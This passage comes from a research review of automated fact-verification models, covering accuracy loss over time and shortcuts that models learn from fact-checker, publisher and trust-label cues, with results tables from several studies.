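| Model | Training cutoff | Claims flagged (%) | Macro-F1, flagged | Macro-F1, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | October 2023 | 23.0 | 56.4 | 46.8 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | January 2025 | 22.9 | 61.1 | 52.5 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | January 2025 | 20.1 | 61.2 | 49.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | August 2025 | 17.1 | 57.7 | 52.8 |
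| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Unknown | 20.3 | 54.8 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Unknown | 29.3 | 57.5 | 47.2 |

Every model did 2 to 11 points worse on the claims it seemed not to know. The ranking also changed, with Gemini 3.0 Flash first on those claims and GPT-5.2 first on the others. Because both groups come from the same three months, a shift in topics over time can't explain the difference.

The flags are only a rough measure of memory, however. On a sample of 180 claims, the two measures of meaning agreed with human judges 76% and 82% of the time. Two statements can also be similar without agreeing, so a model that gives the right subject but the wrong date can still score highly. GPT-5.2 has the latest known cutoff but had the fewest flagged claims, fewer than GPT-4o-mini, whose training ended almost two years earlier. The flags therefore seem to pick out claims about long-established facts more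 than recent leaks. Such facts are also easier to find on the web, which could explain part of the higher scores.

Finally, He and colleagues kept only the 154 claims that no measure flagged for any model. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best macro-F1, at 55.9%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash had the best accuracy, at 63.6%. But 68.2% of these claims are refuted, so always answering "refuted" would be more accurate than any of the six agents. Only 19 of the claims are supported, which makes the macro-F1 scores unstable.

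### Predicting the future from old models

If performance falls with time, developers could retrain the verifier regularly or try to make one that performs well for longer. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) tested the second option in *Temporal Generalization*. Their tasks included predicting and summarising news text, sorting academic papers and classifying satellite images, but not fact verification.

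They trained a model on one period after another and saved its parameters each time. They then tried to construct a better model for the future from these saved versions without using any later data. One approach averages the versions. Another extends the latest change, so that if *θ*<sub>*t*</sub> is the newest version and *θ*<sub>*t*−1</sub> the one before, the prediction is

*θ*<sub>future</sub> = *θ*<sub>*t*</sub> + *α*(*θ*<sub>*t*</sub> − *θ*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)

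where *α* sets how far to go. No method consistently beat simply using the newest version. Even when Madaan and colleagues looked ahead and chose *α* with future data, the best value was often below 1 and sometimes negative, which means moving back towards the older model. Shrinking all the newest parameters slightly helped on the two news-text tasks but not on the others.

Studies claiming that a training method prepares a verifier for future events should therefore include a comparison with the same verifier retrained on the latest available data. Zhu and colleagues made no such comparison. However, retraining requires recent labelled claims, which may not exist for a breaking story.

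Test scores go out of date. Thomas and colleagues followed 19 open models on 12 time-stamped datasets, none of which covered fact verification. Predicting the next year's score from the most recent year's gave an average error about a third smaller than predicting it from the average of all past years. For a verifier in regular use, it makes sense to report accuracy by claim date and give the most weight to the latest claims.

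## How performance changes when the source of claims or evidence changes

Claims come from a speaker or a platform, and a fact-checking organisation selects and rates them. Evidence comes from a publisher, such as a newspaper, a government website or a scientific journal. A model can use either kind of source to help predict the label without comparing the claim with the evidence, but this can stop working on sources that weren't in its training data.

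Fact-checkers choose which claims to check, so knowing which site a claim came from can help a model predict its label. Gupta and Srikumar (2021) gathered claims for *X-FACT* from 85 fact-checking websites that publish in languages other than English. On 54 of these sites, a single label covered more than 80% of the claims, so a model that recognised the site could be right four times out of five without reading any evidence.

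The publisher of the evidence can be just as revealing. In *MultiFC* (Augenstein, Lioma and colleagues, 2019), a collection of real claims, at least 8% of the evidence pages come from fact-checkers' sites, such as Snopes. A page from a site that specialises in debunking rumours is a sign that the claim is false, whatever the page contains.

### Every organisation has its own labels

MultiFC contains 34,918 claims from 26 fact-checking websites, which use 165 labels between them:

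| Organisation | Claims | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact, statements | 15,390 | 9, including "half-true", "pants on fire!" and "full flop" |
| Truth or Fiction | 3,423 | 27, including "truth!", "fiction!" and "grass roots movement!" |
| PolitiFact, promises | 1,361 | 6, including "promise kept" and "stalled" |
| ABC (Australia) | 436 | "in-the-green", "in-between", "in-the-red" |
| Climate Feedback | 38 | "incorrect", "unsupported", "misleading" |
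| HuffPost Canada | 34 | "a little baloney", "some baloney", "a lot of baloney" |

In this collection, Climate Feedback and HuffPost Canada have no label for an accurate claim, so the organisation's name alone rules out "supported". Merging the labels can create more such cues. Karisani and Ji's rule treats every label except "true" as refuted. Applied literally, it turns "truth!" from Truth or Fiction and "in-the-green" from ABC into refuted, and a model could then learn to reject anything written in those sites' style.

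Augenstein and colleagues kept each organisation's labels separate. Their model turns the claim and its evidence into a vector *h* and learns a vector *l* for every label of every organisation. It scores each label by the dot product *l* · *h* and chooses only among the labels that the claim's organisation uses. The model achieved a macro-F1 of 0.492, averaged over the 26 sites, compared with 0.388 for a separate model per site.

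That average overstates the model's performance. The model scored 1.0 on five sites, which the researchers attribute to claims that already contain the verdict, and three of those sites have 34 claims or fewer each. Without the five, the average is 0.37. The model also can't label claims from a new organisation, because it has learned no vectors for that organisation's labels.

### Holding out whole fact-checkers

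A random split puts claims from the same organisation in both the training and test sets. To test on new sources, researchers put everything a source published into a single set. *TRACE* (2025), which scores the reliability of web text, uses 80% of its sources for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. Sites with the same owner should go in the same set, since they may share articles and house style.

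Gupta and Srikumar built X-Fact for this purpose. They mapped each site's ratings by hand to seven labels and made three test sets:

- The in-domain set has 3,826 claims from the fact-checkers used in training.
- The out-of-domain set has 2,368 claims from four fact-checkers absent from training. They publish in Hindi, Indonesian, Italian and Turkish, all of which the training data covers.
- The zero-shot set has 3,381 claims intended to test languages absent from training, and its fact-checkers are new too.

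The models use a multilingual version of BERT, with up to five Google snippets as evidence. Some also receive metadata, which consists of the language, the fact-checker's website, the person who made the claim and the dates of the claim and the review. The scores are macro-F1 in percent, and those of the trained models are averages over four runs:

| What the model reads | In-domain | Out-of-domain | Zero-shot |
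|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always "false") | 6.9 | 10.6 | 7.6 |
| Claim | 38.2 | 16.2 | 14.7 |
| Claim and metadata | 39.4 | 15.4 | 16.7 |
| Claim and random snippets | 37.5 | 16.3 | 14.9 |
| Claim and retrieved snippets | 38.9 | 15.7 | 16.5 |
| Claim, retrieved snippets and metadata | 41.9 | 15.4 | 16.0 |

The best in-domain model scored 26.5 points lower on claims from unseen fact-checkers. Metadata raised its in-domain score by 3 points but didn't improve its out-of-domain score, as would be expected if the model had learned patterns specific to particular sites. The experiment can't confirm this explanation because the researchers added all the metadata fields at once.

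Even on claims from familiar fact-checkers, retrieved snippets beat random ones by only 1.4 points, so these models had mostly learned from the claims' wording, not how to verify them. In a manual check of 100 Hindi examples, only 45% of the snippets contained enough information to judge the claim.

The mix of labels changed as well. If macro-F1 covers all seven labels, the F1 for "false" is seven times the score in the top row, and a share *p* of false claims gives an F1 of 2*p*/(1 + *p*). On that basis, about 32% of in-domain claims and 59% of out-of-domain claims are labelled "false". Some of the fall may therefore occur because the four held-out organisations rate claims "false" more often than those in training. With so few held-out organisations, one unusual rating scale could also account for much of the gap.

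### Recognising a publisher by its text

The clearest evidence that models memorise sources comes from a neighbouring task, judging whether a news article is reliable from its text alone. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, used news articles from 2018 and gave each one the reliability rating of the site that published it. They compared a random split with a split by site. They then went back to the random split and shuffled the ratings among the sites, so that a site's label no longer had anything to do with its reliability. Accuracy is in percent, with the standard deviation over five splits by site:

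| Model | Random split | Split by site | Random split, shuffled ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, title | 77.5 | 67.2 ± 4.1 | 66.3 |
| RoBERTa, title | 85.2 | 70.4 ± 4.3 | 74.4 |
| RoBERTa, title and article | 96.9 | 80.4 ± 11.9 | 95.0 |

When the ratings are shuffled, a model can beat 50% only by recognising which site an article came from and remembering that site's label. RoBERTa still reached 95%, so its 96.9% with the real ratings is not evidence that it learned anything about reliability.

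A split by site is also closer to how people would use such a model. Anyone can block known unreliable sites with a list, so a model is needed only for sites that nobody has rated. But one such split isn't enough to estimate accuracy, because RoBERTa's ranged from below 60% to above 90% depending on which sites were held out. It did best on sites that resembled a training site with the same rating. Zhou and colleagues expect new unreliable sites to behave differently from old ones, which would put accuracy in real use near the lower end of that range.

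Even then, the test measures how well a model guesses a site's rating, which may not match the article's accuracy. For example, the *Daily Mail* accurately reported that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen, but the article is labelled "unreliable" because the site has a low rating.

Tests that split data by source need a trivial baseline. *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (Faye, Icard and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding genre, topic and persuasion techniques to a text model raised its accuracy on unseen sources from 20.5% to 79.5%. However, the text-only model's scores exactly match those from labelling every article reliable, and labelling every article propaganda would also give 79.5% accuracy.

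### Trust labels in fact-checking agents

Some recent systems tell the model how reliable each source is. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) studied language models that receive a claim and several pieces of evidence, each with the website's name and a trust label of high, medium, low or unknown. The labels come mainly from published ratings of websites. The model returns a verdict, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a flag for whether it needs another search, although the experiment never runs that search.

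A source can influence the model through its name, its trust label or its text. Su and colleagues changed only the trust label, and their main test swaps high and low labels. They argue that the swap should change the model's confidence and its search request but not its verdict, because the text of the evidence stays the same.

Confidence and search requests changed as intended in 49 of 50 comparisons, and the verdict often changed too. The next table covers AVeriTeC claims on which the model's confidence was at least 0.7 before or after the swap. Veri-R1 is an existing fact-checking model trained with reinforcement learning.

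| Model | Verdict changed (%) | Switched between supported and refuted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, after training | 8.9 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 15.0 | 2.6 |
| Veri-R1 | 20.3 | 2.6 |

Most verdict changes were to or from "not enough information" (NEI). In one example, two pages from the US immigration agency's own website supported a claim that the agency had removed thousands of gang members. When the pages' labels changed from high to low, a trained model's verdict changed from supported to NEI.

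"Training" here means reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers to each claim, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The reward is

*R* = *R*<sub>format</sub> + *R*<sub>label</sub> + 0.5*R*<sub>evidence</sub>

for following the format, giving the right verdict and citing the right evidence. Nothing in it mentions trust. But every training claim with a low-trust source was refuted, so a model could earn reward by associating "low" with that verdict.

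This artefact doesn't explain the results well. A model that had learned it would switch from supported to refuted more often when labels fell from high to low, yet switches between those two verdicts became rarer in the 8B model. The share of changes involving NEI rose from 6.3% to 12.5%. Training also raised the 8B model's share of NEI verdicts from 16% to 26%. It seems likelier that a model more inclined to choose NEI has more verdicts that a small change can move into or out of that category. The untrained models also changed their verdicts, so the shortcut didn't begin with this training.

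The effect on accuracy was small. These figures are for the trained 4B model on AVeriTeC:

| Correct label | Accuracy, original trust labels (%) | Accuracy, swapped trust labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 49.2 | 45.2 |
| Refuted | 69.7 | 69.6 |
| NEI | 66.2 | 68.5 |

The swap lowered trust for most claims, because 700 of the 984 had high-trust sources and no low-trust ones. The model then labelled fewer claims as supported, and some of the extra NEI answers were right. This is a mild test, since only the trust labels became wrong, not the evidence. A reputable source that publishes a falsehood would be a harder case.

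To weaken the shortcut, Su and colleagues applied counterfactual augmentation to the source, training on each claim once with the original trust labels and once with the labels swapped, while keeping the correct verdict the same. In the 4B model, this reduced verdict changes from 8.9% to 7.8% without lowering accuracy, but it didn't reduce switches between supported and refuted. It had no detectable effect in the 8B model. Telling the models in the prompt not to let trust labels decide the verdict made the problem worse in 14 of 15 cases, probably because the same prompt included advice to hold back when they had only low-trust evidence.

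### Whether to hide the source

There is a strong argument for masking the name of the organisation that checked a claim. A new claim has no fact-checker yet, so a model that relies on the fact-checker's name or the review date depends on information it won't have in use. The speaker's name, however, may be needed to understand the claim, as in "I voted against the bill". An overlap-aware tag can keep the link between the speaker and the claim while hiding the speaker's reputation.

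It is harder to decide whether models should consider who published the evidence. A newspaper that regularly corrects its errors deserves more trust than a site that invents stories, and when two passages contradict each other, their text alone may not show which to believe. *MEDIAREF* (2026) criticises fact-checking systems for often taking retrieved evidence at face value, and recommends giving them background checks on its publishers. According to *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (2024), such a check can cover ownership, funding, past fact-checks and subjects where the source is known to be unreliable. This is far more informative than a name or a one-word trust label, and a reader can dispute it.

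Some evidence suggests that models judge sources badly. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) summarises a large test in which models distinguished reliable sources from unreliable ones at close to chance, and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability. It also cites work which found that models prefer institutions to social media, but lose this preference when the social media source repeats its claim.

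Models aren't necessarily cautious about unknown sources. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), Gemini Flash accepted 93% of claims after a single report from an invented outlet, and identical copies of a report moved other models from "unsure" to "true". Credibility is also easy to fake. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), the least influential of four sources became the most influential when a sound method and statistics were added to its claim. Mathematically impossible statistics worked nearly as well. A propaganda site could exploit the same weakness by copying a newspaper's layout and tone.

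Masking the publisher's name wouldn't fully solve this, because RoBERTa could identify sites from their articles. It would also remove information that a verifier needs when sources conflict. Su and colleagues count any change of verdict after a swap as an error, even when high-trust and low-trust sources disagree. But an editor who learned that the trust ratings were the wrong way round might reasonably change their verdict.

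A sensible compromise is to hide publishers' names from the part of the system that decides whether each passage supports the claim, then use the publishers' records to set the confidence or weigh passages that disagree. Su and colleagues suggest a similar separation but didn't build it or mask the names, so their results don't show how much hiding them would reduce accuracy. Running one verifier on the same evidence with real names, tags and invented names would measure the reduction, provided the test includes conflicting passages and publishers absent from training.
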